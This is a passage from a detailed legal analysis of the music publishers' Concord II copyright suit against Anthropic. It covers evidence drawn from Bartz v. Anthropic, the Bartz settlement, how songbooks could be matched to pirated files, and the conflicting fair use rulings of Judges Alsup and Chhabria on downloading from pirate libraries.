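Anthropic has already used the three-year limit against authors who left the Bartz settlement to sue on their own. One group, which includes the journalist John Carreyrou, sued on 22 December 2025. Anthropic pointed to a paper it had put online on 9 December 2021 that disclosed its use of the pirated collection Books3, as Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic moves to dismiss John Carreyrou's lawsuit filed by 5 authors* (2026) reported. Anthropic argued that the authors had not said when they learned of the infringement or given any reason for the three-year period to start late. The case was still open in October 2026, when both sides agreed to private mediation, according to PayAuthors' *Joint filing* (2026).

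The same paper would be weak evidence against the music publishers. Their torrenting claim is about LibGen and PiLiMi, and Anthropic downloaded nothing from PiLiMi until seven months after the paper appeared. Anthropic could argue that a company known to use one pirated collection might well have used others. But that is a lot to expect a music publisher to infer in 2021 from a technical paper by a company with no product on the market.

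A closer parallel is *Shakespeare v. Anthropic*, in which 102 authors who opted out are suing over torrenting. PayAuthors' *Anthropic's reply* (2026) reports that Anthropic argues a single sentence covering 875 works is not enough to invoke the discovery rule. The publishers are better prepared on this point because they have identified the court order from which they say they learned of the copying.

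The authors suing in *Shakespeare* also argue that Bartz paused the limitation period for them, as a class action normally does for members of the class. Anthropic replies that the Bartz complaint did not include claims about distribution or about its central library, so the limitation period for those claims kept running. The publishers probably can't use this argument, because the Bartz class consisted of people with rights in books. Even if they could, it would not make their LibGen claim timely. Under the injury rule, the period for that download ended in June 2024, two months before Bartz was filed.

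Judge P. Casey Pitts will hear Anthropic's motion to dismiss *Shakespeare* on 17 December 2026, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Pitts sets the schedule in the opt-out authors' BitTorrent suit* (2026). Judge Lee would not have to follow his decision, but it could be an early sign of how judges in her district will treat claims about downloads this old.

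## The evidence from the authors' case against Anthropic

Most of what the publishers know about the downloads comes from Bartz, a lawsuit that the writers Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson filed against Anthropic in August 2024. They sued in the federal district where Concord II is now pending, accusing Anthropic of copying their books from pirate libraries and training its models on them. Judge William Alsup ruled on fair use on 23 June 2025, and on 17 July he let the authors bring a class action on behalf of others with the same grievance. Anthropic agreed to settle the next month, so no jury heard the evidence.

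At the end of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025), Judge Alsup explained that he had accepted the authors' version of events for the pirated copies because Anthropic was the party asking for summary judgment. The benefit of the doubt goes to the side opposing such a request, so his account of the facts should not be read as findings made after a trial. Anthropic seems not to have contested the basic facts, though. In his *Order on Class Certification*, Alsup wrote that there was "no question" that Anthropic had torrented five million files from LibGen and two million from PiLiMi.

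### The downloads and the library

Anthropic's first pirated collection was Books3. Mann downloaded its 196,640 books in January or February 2021, within weeks of the company's founding, and according to the *Order on Fair Use* he knew they were pirated. When he torrented LibGen that June, he set a program to pause the download if the disk filled up. While he waited, he fetched LibGen's catalogue separately and started exploring it.

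Anthropic added the PiLiMi files in July 2022. The combined total of seven million is a count of files, and many popular books appear in it more than once. An expert witness for Anthropic looked for 82 popular titles and found at least 65 of them in each of the three pirated collections. When Anthropic estimated possible damages in Bartz, it assumed five million separate works.

Anthropic kept the files in what its employees called a "research library" or "generalized data area". Alsup quoted an internal plan to "store everything forever" and its statement that there was no compelling reason to delete a book. He also wrote that hundreds of engineers could open the files and copy them for other purposes. In February 2024 the company hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, and began buying and scanning millions of printed books. It still kept the pirated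 files. The library's permanence was important to Alsup, who treated it as a use of the books separate from training and refused to excuse it as fair use.

The orders help the publishers much less on uploading. The authors sued only over the making of copies, so Alsup had no reason to decide whether Anthropic's computers had also sent pieces of the books to other people. The publishers will have to prove the uploading part of their torrenting claim with other evidence.

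### Whether the pirated files trained Claude

Alsup found evidence that engineers had trained several language models on at least two portions of LibGen and four of PiLiMi. According to internal documents, Anthropic later became "not so gung ho about" training on pirated books "for legal reasons", and its models took a "performance hit" when it stopped. That drop in performance was one reason it looked for books to buy.

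Anthropic stated in the settlement agreement that the training data for its commercially released language models included nothing from LibGen or PiLiMi. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who had taken over the case, quoted this statement in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), but she did not investigate whether it was true.

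The two accounts are compatible if the models in Alsup's account were experimental ones that Anthropic never sold. Alsup seems to contradict this in one line of his order, where he wrote that Anthropic had used the authors' books to train "Claude and its precursors". But Anthropic had also bought and scanned printed copies of every book at issue, so it could have trained Claude on those.

Outsiders can't yet check Anthropic's statement. During Bartz, the company gave the plaintiffs a spreadsheet showing what data it had used to train various models, then took it back in April 2025. The two sides were still arguing about the spreadsheet when Alsup ruled.

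If the statement is true, the torrented songbooks don't help the publishers' training claim, and the publishers will have to trace their lyrics to other sources. But the downloads would then also be harder to defend as a step towards building Claude. The statement doesn't cover Books3.

### Who knew and who decided

The publishers are suing Amodei and Mann personally, so they need evidence of what each man did. A judge's account supports some of that evidence, but the rest so far consists only of the publishers' description of testimony.

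| Evidence | Where it comes from | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Mann torrented LibGen in June 2021, knowing that the books were pirated | Court's statement, on the authors' version of the facts | Mann's own copying |
| A co-founder greeted PiLiMi with "[J]ust in time!" and a colleague replied "zlibrary my beloved" | Internal messages that Alsup quoted | Staff wanted the second collection |
| Anthropic wanted to avoid a "legal/practice/business slog" | Amodei's phrase, as Alsup quoted it | A motive for not buying books |
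| Amodei and the head of training discussed what it would cost to buy every book in LibGen | Court's statement, citing an internal document | Amodei knew about LibGen by about 2024 |
| Amodei called LibGen "sketchy" but approved the download | Publishers' allegation, citing Mann's testimony | Amodei's knowledge and approval in 2021 |
| Amodei and Mann discussed and authorised the PiLiMi download | Publishers' allegation, with no document or testimony cited for it in January | Both men's responsibility for 2022 |

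The evidence against Mann is strongest for LibGen, because Alsup named him as the person who downloaded the files. For PiLiMi, Alsup named only the company as the downloader. He described a co-founder who announced that the files were available and explained that Anthropic was taking only those "not in LibGen", but he did not name that person. In April the publishers alleged that Mann had directed the employees who downloaded the PiLiMi files.

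Amodei's phrase about the "slog" is probably the most quoted piece of evidence in the case, but its context is unclear. Judge Alsup wrote that Anthropic could have bought books but "preferred to steal them" to avoid a "legal/practice/business slog", as Amodei put it. The words about stealing are Alsup's. He didn't date Amodei's remark or quote the full sentence. He cited the same exhibit when he described Turvey's job in 2024, which was to acquire books lawfully with as little "slog" as possible. A jury would need to see the whole document to decide whether Amodei was explaining the 2021 downloads, the 2024 purchases or something more general. The publishers treat the remark as an admission he made at the time of the downloads.

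Mann's deposition could resolve much of this. Lawyers in Bartz questioned him under oath before trial on 15 and 18 August 2025, after both of Alsup's orders. Citing the transcript, the publishers allege that Mann downloaded part of LibGen for training while at OpenAI, where he and Amodei worked before they founded Anthropic, and discussed it with Amodei and Tom Brown. They allege that he consulted Amodei, Jared Kaplan and other senior people before doing the same at Anthropic. They also allege that what they call Anthropic's "Archive Team" had described LibGen as a "blatant violation of copyright".

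So far this is only the publishers' summary of Mann's testimony, which quotes few of the original words. The publishers also cite the same pages of the transcript, 396 to 398, for both the discussions at OpenAI and Amodei's approval at Anthropic. Mann may well have covered both subjects there. But if Amodei called LibGen "sketchy" while he was at OpenAI, the remark would show what he knew before 2021, not that he approved anything at Anthropic.

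Alsup did not write in either order that Amodei had approved a download. The main public evidence that Amodei approved one in 2021 is therefore what Mann, now his co-defendant, said under oath. PayAuthors noted in its summary of the complaint that no court had ruled on these allegations.

### Using the evidence in a second lawsuit

A judge's account of the facts in one case is generally not evidence of those facts in another, so the publishers can't use Alsup's orders to prove the downloads to a jury. They will need the documents and witnesses that the orders relied on. Some of the Bartz filings remained sealed until 21 January 2026, a week before the publishers sued.

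US evidence rules allow the publishers to use much of this material. Courts normally exclude hearsay, which is an out-of-court statement offered to prove that what it says is true. But a party can't use this rule to keep out its own statements when an opponent offers them as evidence. Messages that Anthropic's employees wrote about their work count as Anthropic's statements for this purpose. The publishers can also use Mann's deposition against him, and probably against Anthropic, because he testified about his job while he worked there.

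Amodei is better protected because he was not a defendant in Bartz and his lawyers had no chance to question Mann. If the publishers want to use Mann's account against Amodei, they will probably have to question Mann again with Amodei's lawyers present. They should be able to, since Mann is a defendant, but his memory may have faded or he may explain his earlier answers differently.

Some of Anthropic's concessions in the authors' case don't carry over to the publishers' case at all. For the purposes of its fair use motion, Anthropic accepted that it had acted in bad faith when it took the pirated copies, but argued that this did not matter to fair use. Lawyers often concede a point this way to get a quick ruling on another, so the concession was not a confession, and the publishers could not rely on it as one.

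The legal rulings don't apply in this case either. Judge Lee sits in the same district as Alsup did and may find his reasoning persuasive, but one trial judge's decisions do not bind another. A rule called issue preclusion can stop a defendant from arguing a point again after losing it, even against a new opponent, but only if the first court actually decided the point and its decision became final.

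Alsup came close to finding Anthropic liable. In June 2025 he rejected its fair use defence for the pirated library and said there would be a trial on those copies and the resulting damages. In July he wrote that his earlier order "makes clear that Anthropic is liable for all pirated copies". The publishers can quote that sentence, but the authors had never asked for a judgment on liability, and the case settled before any trial. Judge Martínez-Olguín's final judgment of 20 July 2026 puts the settlement into effect and does not decide whether Anthropic broke the law.

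Judge Alsup held in Bartz that training on the authors' books was fair use, but the publishers were not parties to that case, so they are free to argue the opposite.

The publishers also cannot tell a jury that Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with the authors shows it was liable. The evidence rules generally bar parties from using a settlement to prove that a disputed claim was valid or what it was worth, partly because defendants would otherwise be afraid to settle.

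### What the Bartz settlement covered

Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion and will get no money back if some owners don't file claims. The final approval order puts the number of works at 482,460, so the settlement comes to about $3,100 per work, which the court rounded to $3,000. The judge then deducted about $102 million for the authors' lawyers, who had asked for $187.5 million, and set aside about $21 million for expenses. If the rest is split equally among all the listed works, the payment for each will be roughly $2,850, which the author and publisher will usually divide.

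To qualify, a book had to meet several conditions:

- It was in the version of LibGen or PiLiMi that Anthropic downloaded.
- It had an ISBN, the standard number that identifies an edition of a book, or an ASIN, Amazon's equivalent.
- Someone had registered it with the US Copyright Office within five years of publication.
- The registration also came before Anthropic's download or within three months of publication.
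- It appeared on a document called the Works List.

The last condition overrides the others. Judge Martínez-Olguín acknowledged complaints that some books met all the criteria but were missing from the list. She said their owners had given up nothing and could sue separately.

Only about 7% of the seven million files led to a payment. Some of the others were duplicates, and some were copies of books that had been registered late or not at all, but the judge gave no breakdown. When Alsup certified the class, Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025) warned that nobody knew how many of the books had been registered. Authors Alliance, which represents authors who want their work to be widely read, also asked whether anyone even knew which books the case was about.

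#### Songbooks

The class definition covers "any work" with an ISBN or ASIN that meets the registration rules, and it does not exclude songbooks. A guitar book from Hal Leonard has an ISBN like any other book. Some songbooks may therefore be on the list, but Judge Martínez-Olguín did not mention them in her order, so we can't tell from it how many there are.

Even if a songbook is on the settlement's list, the music publishers' claims over the songs in it have probably survived. The settlement pays whoever owns the right to copy the listed book, and it identifies each work by its copyright registration number. A songbook and the songs in it normally have different registrations and often different owners. If Hal Leonard accepted $3,000 for a book of Creedence Clearwater Revival songs, it would have settled its own claim over the book, but it could not have settled Concord's claim over a song.

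Anthropic might have an argument where a single registration covers both the book and the songs, or where one of the music publishers owned rights in a listed book and did not opt out of the settlement in time. The parties would need to compare the Works List with Exhibit A, the publishers' list of 714 songs, to find any such cases.

#### What the authors gave up

The class members released their past claims about what went into Anthropic's systems, including claims about downloading, storing and training on the listed works. They kept any claims about what Claude produces or about conduct on or after 25 August 2025. By April 2026, owners had claimed money for 91.3% of the works and had made only 350 valid and timely requests to leave the class, covering 1,802 works.

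Some authors objected that $3,000 was too little when the law allows up to $150,000. Judge Martínez-Olguín replied that they were underestimating the risk. She quoted Alsup's view that the authors had "a strong case on the downloading" but could not be certain of winning. That assessment is useful because the publishers' claim is very similar, though neither judge was considering songs.

Anthropic also agreed to destroy the files it took from LibGen and PiLiMi, and any copies made from them, except those the law requires it to preserve. The exception matters to the publishers because the files are the best evidence of which songs Anthropic had. A company normally has to preserve relevant evidence while someone is suing it, so Anthropic should have to keep at least the songbooks until Concord II is over.

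### Matching a song to a file

For the torrenting claim, the publishers have to get from a song on their list to a file on Anthropic's computers. "Have You Ever Seen The Rain" is on the list, and it also appears in *Creedence Clearwater Revival: Easy Guitar*, one of the books that Concord Music Group and the others say Anthropic took. A full proof for this song would go roughly as follows:

1. The publishers find the guitar book in a pirate library's catalogue, where each book has its own row with a title, author, publisher, year and ISBN.
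2. They use the ISBN to identify the edition, and check a printed copy to confirm that it contains the song.
3. They take the file's "hash" from the same row. This is a short code that a program calculates from the contents of a file, so that identical files always have identical codes.
4. They calculate the hash of the file that Anthropic actually stored. If the two codes match, Anthropic received the same file that the library had catalogued.
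5. They open the file, find the song and compare it with the composition they registered.
6. They prove that one of them owned the song.

The complaint covers the first step and part of the second, since it names the songs in each book. The publishers say the catalogues came from the pirate libraries themselves and are not confidential, so the publishers could search them without Anthropic's help. They need the files for the later steps. In Concord I, they won an order for the text of both collections, but they may need permission to use that material in the new case.

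Anthropic's treatment of the catalogue could also count against the company. After downloading LibGen's catalogue in 2021, the co-founder pointed out to colleagues which column held the ISBN and which held the hash. Alsup thought a jury could conclude that Anthropic had adopted the catalogue as its own list of what it had copied, which would make it an admission. An Anthropic employee swore that the company had not created this data and had never relied on it to identify particular books in LibGen. A jury in Concord II may have to choose between these accounts.

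#### Whether the file contains the song

A catalogue entry can be wrong because the file is empty, incomplete or a different book. Anthropic raised all of these problems in Bartz, but Alsup was not persuaded. Out of five million LibGen files, Anthropic's expert, Mohit Iyyer, identified ten with no book in them. He also found 13,733 complaints that LibGen's users had posted over several years, about one for every 400 books in Anthropic's copy. If songbooks have a similar error rate, only one or two of the several hundred the publishers have found would be faulty.

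Songbooks call for more care, however, because two missing pages could contain the only relevant song, while a novel missing two pages is still almost complete.

A method that worked for the authors may also work less well here. Their expert, Ben Zhao, split each book into sentences, discarded those shorter than ten words and calculated hashes for the rest, which let him recognise a book even if its catalogue entry was wrong. Lyrics have short lines and often no full stops, and sheet music splits words into syllables beneath the notes. A file made up only of scanned images may contain no text to compare. The hash in the catalogue avoids this problem because it depends on the whole file, not on readable text. With 714 songs, a person could also open the files and check them by eye.

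A match with PiLiMi needs an extra check because its catalogue also lists files that Anthropic chose not to download. If the guitar book appears in that catalogue, Anthropic may have skipped that copy, but only because it thought it already had the book from LibGen. The book would probably have been in the central library either way, but the date of the download, and perhaps the person responsible for it, would be different.

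The publishers would have more trouble with Books3, which matters to their training claim. It came without a catalogue, so its files could be identified only by their names, one of which was just "math". Of its 196,640 files, 1,284 were empty and about 3,750 more contained only part of a book. For these reasons, Alsup refused to let the authors sue as a class over Books3.

#### Which edition

Songbooks often have similar titles, and two editions of the same greatest hits collection can contain different songs. Each edition has its own ISBN, which usually identifies it, but if that field is blank or wrong, the publishers would have to rely on the file itself.

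Song titles cause a similar problem. "Radioactive" is on the publishers' list, and both Imagine Dragons and Kings of Leon have had a song of that name. A table of contents that gives only titles would not always show which composition a book contains.

#### Who owns the song

ISBNs are less useful to the music publishers than they were to the authors. A novel's ISBN leads to the copyright registration for the novel, which is the work the author is suing over. With a songbook, the ISBN leads to the registration for the book, and the publishers then need a separate registration and a chain of contracts for each song in it.

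John Fogerty wrote "Have You Ever Seen The Rain" for Creedence Clearwater Revival, and Concord came to own the publishing rights. In January 2023 Fogerty announced that he had bought back a majority interest in his Creedence songs from Concord. Both of Anthropic's downloads happened before that, and the right to sue over past copying normally stays with the seller unless the contract transfers it. So Concord probably still has its claim, but Anthropic is entitled to ask for the contract.

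## Whether downloading from pirate libraries can be excused

If the publishers prove that Anthropic torrented a file containing one of their songs, and they didn't sue too late, Anthropic will need a legal excuse for copying it. The obvious one is fair use. In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco considered whether fair use excused downloading books from pirate libraries, and they reached opposite conclusions within two days of each other.

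Anthropic has not yet had to set out its defence to the torrenting claim in Concord II. On 3 August 2026 it asked Judge Lee to dismiss the publishers' claims about Claude's output and copyright management information, but not the torrenting claim against the company, according to PayAuthors' *Dario Amodei asks the court to dismiss the music publishers' direct torrenting* (2026). Amodei asked her to dismiss the torrenting claim only against himself. Anthropic did not admit the claim by not seeking its dismissal. Fair use usually depends on facts that come out in discovery, so companies often save the defence for summary judgment.

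### The publishers' argument

Concord Music Group and the other publishers call each download "a standalone act of unmistakable, irredeemable infringement". Their reasoning has four steps:

1. When Anthropic saved a songbook, it made a complete copy of every song in the book. The Ninth Circuit held in *Columbia Pictures v. Fung* (2013) that downloading copyrighted material without permission infringes the reproduction right.
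2. A judge has to assess each use of a copy separately. The Supreme Court said so in 2023 in *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith*, a case about Warhol's portraits of the singer Prince.
3. Anthropic kept the books in a permanent library for any purpose that might come up. That is a use in its own right, and libraries normally pay for their books.
4. If Anthropic later trained a model on some of the books, the training was another use. Even if it was fair, it can't excuse the earlier download.

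The first two steps are fairly safe. Judges disagree about the other two, so the publishers exaggerate when they say Anthropic has "no plausible defense of any kind". BMG used the same theory when it sued Anthropic in March 2026, calling the library copies a "separate standalone act of infringement".

### Pirated, purchased and training copies in Bartz

The publishers took most of this argument from Judge Alsup's fair use order of 23 June 2025, *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*. Even the word "irredeemable" echoes his. Anthropic had told him that it copied the authors' books for a single use, which was training. The authors said there were at least two, because Anthropic had first built a library and then picked books from it for training. Alsup agreed with the authors and ruled separately on three groups of copies:

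| Copies | How Anthropic made them | Ruling | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training copies | Copied selected books from the library into training sets | Fair use | Training a model is highly transformative |
| Scanned library copies | Bought printed books, scanned them and destroyed the paper | Fair use | Each digital copy replaced a paper one, and nobody outside Anthropic received it |
| Pirated library copies | Downloaded them without paying | Not excused | Each one took the place of a copy that Anthropic could have bought |

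The scanned and pirated books went into the same library, and engineers could choose either for training. Alsup distinguished them mainly because Anthropic had paid for the printed books it scanned. A buyer may keep a book indefinitely, and Alsup thought scanning it merely changed its format. Anthropic had no right to keep the pirated books in any format.

Anthropic allegedly bought and scanned some songbooks too. If it torrented a songbook in 2021, then bought and scanned the same one in 2024, Alsup's reasoning would excuse the scan but not the download, even if the pages were identical. He added that a later purchase does not remove liability for the earlier copy, though it may affect the statutory damages.

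Alsup drew on *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco*, a 1990s case about an oil company whose researchers photocopied articles from scientific journals. Texaco had paid for the journals in its central library, but it lost the case over the extra copies that researchers kept in their own offices. Alsup thought Anthropic was in a worse position because it had not paid even for the library copies.

Alsup also doubted that anyone could ever justify downloading a book from a pirate site when they could have bought it, even if they used the file for training at once and then deleted it. But he said he did not need to decide the case on that basis, because Anthropic had kept books after deciding not to train on them. The Canadian lawyer Barry Sookman (2025) noted in *Anthropic AI decision on copyright fair use* that Alsup did not rule on whether a company could fairly download pirated works for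 training.

The publishers therefore go further than Alsup did when they claim that no download can be excused. They may not need to, since they say Anthropic kept their songbooks in the same permanent library.

### Judge Chhabria's approach in Kadrey

Two days later, Judge Chhabria ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025). Thirteen authors, including Sarah Silverman and Junot Díaz, had sued over the training of Llama, Meta's family of language models. Meta had torrented LibGen and Anna's Archive, a compilation of pirate libraries, and had downloaded at least 666 copies of the authors' books.

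Chhabria agreed with Alsup that downloading a book and training on it are different uses. But he held that a judge must consider the download in light of its ultimate purpose. Because Meta downloaded the books to train Llama, a purpose he considered highly transformative, he treated the downloading as transformative too.

He also thought it circular to call a download piracy and conclude that it can't be fair use, since the defence is meant to determine whether the copying was unlawful. He wrote that it would almost certainly be fair use for a researcher to download books from a pirate library solely to write an article about pirate libraries.

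The two judges read the Google Books precedent differently. In that case, an appeals court excused Google for scanning library books to build a search tool. Chhabria cited it to show that judges should look at a copier's overall purpose. Alsup stressed that Google had started with copies that libraries were authorised to hold and had taken great care to secure its scans.

Under Chhabria's approach, downloading from a pirate library can still count against a company if it helps the pirates, for instance by bringing them advertising revenue. The authors had no evidence that it did. The music publishers allege that Anthropic helped keep pirate libraries going, but the only reason they give is that such libraries need users to survive.

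The judges disagreed about the law and also had different facts before them. Chhabria concluded that every Meta download the authors had identified was ultimately for training, while Alsup had evidence that Anthropic wanted a permanent library for many purposes. Judge Lee could therefore adopt Chhabria's test and still decide against Anthropic.

### Which way the later rulings lean

Judge Lee is free to choose between the two approaches. The settlement ended Bartz before the Ninth Circuit could review Alsup's order, and the plaintiffs in Kadrey normally can't appeal Chhabria's until their case is over.

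The best clue to Lee's view is her decision in another torrenting case. Strike 3 Holdings and Counterlife Media, which own adult films, accuse Meta of torrenting at least 2,396 of them to train AI models. Meta argued that the companies had to allege it trained specific models on their films. Lee rejected this argument on 11 June in her *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss* (2026). She explained that owners who sue over copying during training must allege that the defendant trained on their works, but these companies were suing over the torrenting itself.

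The music publishers frame their torrenting claim the same way, so Lee's order suggests that they can prove infringement without addressing training. Meta did not dispute at that stage that downloading and uploading are infringing acts, and Lee did not discuss fair use, so the order does not settle whether training could excuse the download.

In his March 2026 *Order Granting Motion for Leave to File Fourth Amended Complaint* in Kadrey, Chhabria described three copyright claims that authors could bring against Meta: training, uploading, and helping others infringe. He did not list downloading separately, which suggests that he still treats it as part of training. That somewhat favors Anthropic. But he also stressed that Meta won in 2025 because the authors' lawyers produced no meaningful evidence of market harm, not because copying books for training is fair use.

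Judge Martínez-Olguín did not have to choose between the two approaches when she approved the Bartz settlement in July 2026.

Older appeals court rulings on file sharing favour the publishers. In *A&M Records v. Napster* (2001), the Ninth Circuit rejected a fair use defence for people who swapped songs online. The Seventh Circuit did the same in *BMG Music v. Gonzalez* (2005) for a woman who said she had downloaded songs to decide which ones to buy. Alsup cited both rulings. Anthropic will say its case is different because it used its downloads to make something new, which those downloaders did not do.

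### Anthropic's best replies

Anthropic's strongest argument is probably that it downloaded the books to train language models, so a judge should assess the downloads by that purpose. This argument worked for Meta, but Anthropic weakens it by maintaining that it trained no commercial Claude model on the files from LibGen or PiLiMi.

That position weakens the argument but does not rule it out. Alsup had evidence that Anthropic trained some models on parts of both collections, and that it studied the effects of using more books, fewer books or different ones. Chhabria accepted a similar experiment by Meta. The authors suing Meta said it had first downloaded LibGen, in October 2022, only to test whether the books made good training data, and he called this a reasonable first step. He also wrote that fair use does not require a company to make as few copies as possible, so Anthropic would not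 necessarily lose just because it left some files unused.

But Anthropic would have to show that it took all seven million files for training, even though it kept them after becoming reluctant to train on pirated books. The publishers are suing over songbooks. Anthropic used only portions of the collections in its experiments, and Alsup did not say whether those portions included any songbooks. Anthropic has to prove fair use, so gaps in the evidence would count against it. In Bartz, it resisted putting on record which books it had used for training, and Alsup held that against the company.

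The publishers are also likely to quote Anthropic's lawyers from the Bartz hearing. The lawyers said that "you can't just bless yourself by saying I have a research purpose" and then take any textbook you want. According to Alsup, Anthropic also said that fair use would not excuse piracy by someone who kept the pirated copies for other purposes. A lawyer's argument in one case generally doesn't bind a company in another, but Anthropic would have to explain why its library was different.

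Another possible defence comes from cases about copies that a company makes while developing something new. In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), the Ninth Circuit excused Accolade for copying Sega's code to learn how to make compatible games. Alsup and Chhabria both refused to apply the case as AI companies wanted. Alsup pointed out that Accolade had bought its game cartridges before copying them. Chhabria said Accolade had only wanted the functional parts of the code, whereas a language model learns from an author's choice and order of words.

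Anthropic also told Alsup that it could have obtained the books without paying the authors, by borrowing them or buying them second-hand. Alsup answered that Anthropic had done neither. The same argument applies to songbooks, since the music publishers would have earned nothing if Anthropic had bought a used copy of the *Harry Styles Songbook*. It seems more useful for keeping damages down than for avoiding liability.

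Anthropic has a stronger argument that bad faith should not decide whether a use is fair. Alsup wrote that he did not base his decision on bad faith, and Chhabria doubted that it was especially relevant. The internal messages in which staff welcomed a new pirate library may therefore not help the publishers much on fair use, though they matter more to whether any infringement was wilful.

### One songbook under the four factors

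The publishers say the torrented books include *Elton John: Greatest Hits Songbook*, a licensed collection that contains "Rocket Man". Neither Alsup nor Chhabria considered a songbook, but their reasoning suggests how each might assess this one:

| Factor | On Alsup's reasoning | On Chhabria's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the use | Against Anthropic, because the file took the place of a copy it could have bought | For Anthropic, if it downloaded the book for training |
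| Nature of the work | Against Anthropic, because songs are creative | Against Anthropic, but with little weight because the songs were already published |
| Amount used | Against Anthropic, because it had no right to any of the book | For Anthropic, if training reasonably required the whole work |
| Effect on the market | Against Anthropic, because the download displaced a sale | For Anthropic, unless there is evidence of substantial harm beyond the lost sale |

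The amount used could be a bigger problem for Anthropic with a songbook than with a novel. A language model can learn much more from the words of "Rocket Man" than from the printed notes, so it isn't clear that Anthropic needed to copy the tune. Anthropic could reply that the words and music came in the same file.

The market for songbooks also differs from the market for novels. People buy a novel to read it, so a pirated copy replaces the main product. A song has many other sources of income, and songbooks usually bring in only a small part of the total. When someone pirates a songbook instead of buying it, the company that published the book loses the sale, but the music publishers lose only a royalty, which they may have to share with the owners of the other songs in the book.

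Anthropic can therefore say that one lost sale had almost no effect on the value of "Rocket Man". Alsup rejected a similar argument about the authors' books because a judge also has to consider what would happen if everyone were free to do the same. If any company with a research project could take songbooks from pirate sites, sales of sheet music could fall sharply. Musicians and teachers buy sheet music so they can play a song, and a recording is no substitute. The publishers also say that Anthropic torrented single pieces of sheet music, for which the lost royalty would be for one song only.

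Their argument is weaker for files that contain only lyrics, because anyone can read many lyrics for free on licensed websites, which pay the publishers.

It may also matter whether a book was still on sale. Alsup distinguished earlier cases in which people had copied material they could not buy or borrow, noting that Anthropic could have bought the authors' books. Songbooks sometimes go out of print, and Anthropic would have a better excuse for downloading one of those, unless it could easily have found a second-hand copy.

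### Proving that Anthropic uploaded songs

Distribution is a separate right, so the publishers could win on uploading even if a judge excused every download. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *How Kadrey seeks to become Bartz II* (2025) described the uploading claim against Meta as a second chance for authors who had lost over the downloads. An uploading claim would give the publishers much the same chance, but it would not bring them a second award of statutory damages for the same song.

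The publishers infer the uploads from how BitTorrent normally works. Chhabria declined to make the same inference about Meta because users can change the default settings, and he treated distribution as something the authors would have to prove separately.

The parties in Kadrey distinguish between two kinds of uploading. "Leeching", as they use the word, means uploading pieces of a file while still downloading the rest, and "seeding" means uploading after the download is complete. A Meta engineer wrote a script to prevent seeding, but apparently not leeching. The authors argue that Meta must therefore have uploaded at least some of the data. Meta replies that this would not prove it uploaded any of the authors' books.

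Anthropic could say the same about songs. To prove that it distributed a particular song, the publishers would probably have to show:

- how Anthropic had set up its BitTorrent program for each download;
- that the program actually sent data to other computers;
- that this data included pieces of a file containing the song;
- that those pieces amounted to a copy of the song or a substantial part of it.

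Mann should be able to explain the settings for the LibGen download, since he set the program to pause if the disk filled up. The publishers' lawyers can ask him what else he changed. Logs might show how much data the program sent, if Anthropic still has them after five years.

The last item could be the hardest to prove, because BitTorrent sends files in pieces and Anthropic may never have sent a whole song to anyone. Chhabria may have been referring to this in his March 2026 order when he mentioned, without explaining, that Meta might have a defence to the uploading claim "based on the mechanics of torrenting". He added that the defence might not work against a claim that Meta had helped other people to infringe.

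The film companies suing Meta had much better evidence of uploading when they filed their case. They use software that detects people sharing their films, and they archive its findings. According to Lee's *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss*, they traced 157 downloads to 47 internet addresses belonging to Meta, and thousands more to addresses they say Meta secretly controlled. They also allege that computers at these addresses continuously distributed 1,335 of the films for at least three days after downloading them.

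Meta suggested that employees or visitors might have been responsible. Lee thought the companies had plausibly alleged a coordinated effort by Meta, partly because the addresses had torrented episodes of *Ted Lasso* out of order, which is not how a person would normally watch a series. The music publishers don't need to infer who downloaded the books, because Anthropic's own records show it, but they cite no comparable record of uploads.

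Meta also argues that any uploading was fair use. Uploading looks harder to defend than downloading, because sending a book to strangers does not in itself help train a model. Meta could answer that uploading sped up its downloads and so helped it collect its training data.

The authors' opening brief on uploading is due on 11 December 2026 under the schedule Chhabria set in March, according to AI Law Wiki's *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc*. He will hear arguments on 25 February 2027, as Chat GPT Is Eating the World reported in *Kadrey v. Meta gets scheduling order* (2026). His decision could show the publishers how much proof of uploading they will need.

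## Whether training Claude on song lyrics is fair use

The torrenting claim covers only 714 songs, so nearly all of the $3 billion depends on the training claim, which covers 20,517. Because Anthropic has admitted in Concord I that it trained Claude on lyrics, the outcome will probably depend on whether fair use excuses the copying.

Neither side has yet argued in Concord II whether training Claude on song lyrics is fair use. They have argued it at length before the same judge in Concord I, the 2023 lawsuit over 499 songs and older versions of Claude. There, the publishers have examples of lyrics that Claude printed, which they have not yet produced in Concord II. That difference limits how far a ruling in Concord I would apply to Concord II.

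### The motions over 499 songs

In Concord Music Group's *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026), filed on 23 March, the publishers asked Judge Lee for summary judgment that Anthropic infringed all 499 songs, both by copying the lyrics for training and by printing them in Claude's answers, and that fair use excuses neither. Anthropic responded with its own motion on 20 April. According to PayAuthors, it called the training transformative and said that users, not the company, cause any lyrics to appear in Claude's answers. The publishers replied on 17 August, and PayAuthors summarised the reply in *Publishers answer that Anthropic's own claim it does not need their lyrics* (2026).

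Judge Lee had planned to hear both motions in July. Her 90-day pause moved the hearing to 21 October, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Lee stays Concord Music v. Anthropic I 90 days* (2026). She could deny both motions and leave the question for trial.

The blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World lists six outside briefs. Record labels, songwriters' groups, book and news publishers and the Authors Guild support the music publishers. Technology trade groups, a group of copyright professors and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an online civil liberties group, support Anthropic. The blog's author disclosed taking part in the professors' brief.

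### What the lyrics were for

The Supreme Court's 2023 decision in *Warhol* changed how courts assess the first factor, the purpose of the use. Andy Warhol had based a portrait of Prince on a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith, and his foundation later licensed the portrait to a magazine. Although Warhol had added a new style, the Court held that the first factor favoured Goldsmith because both pictures served the same purpose, illustrating magazine stories about Prince, and the foundation had no other good reason for the copying.

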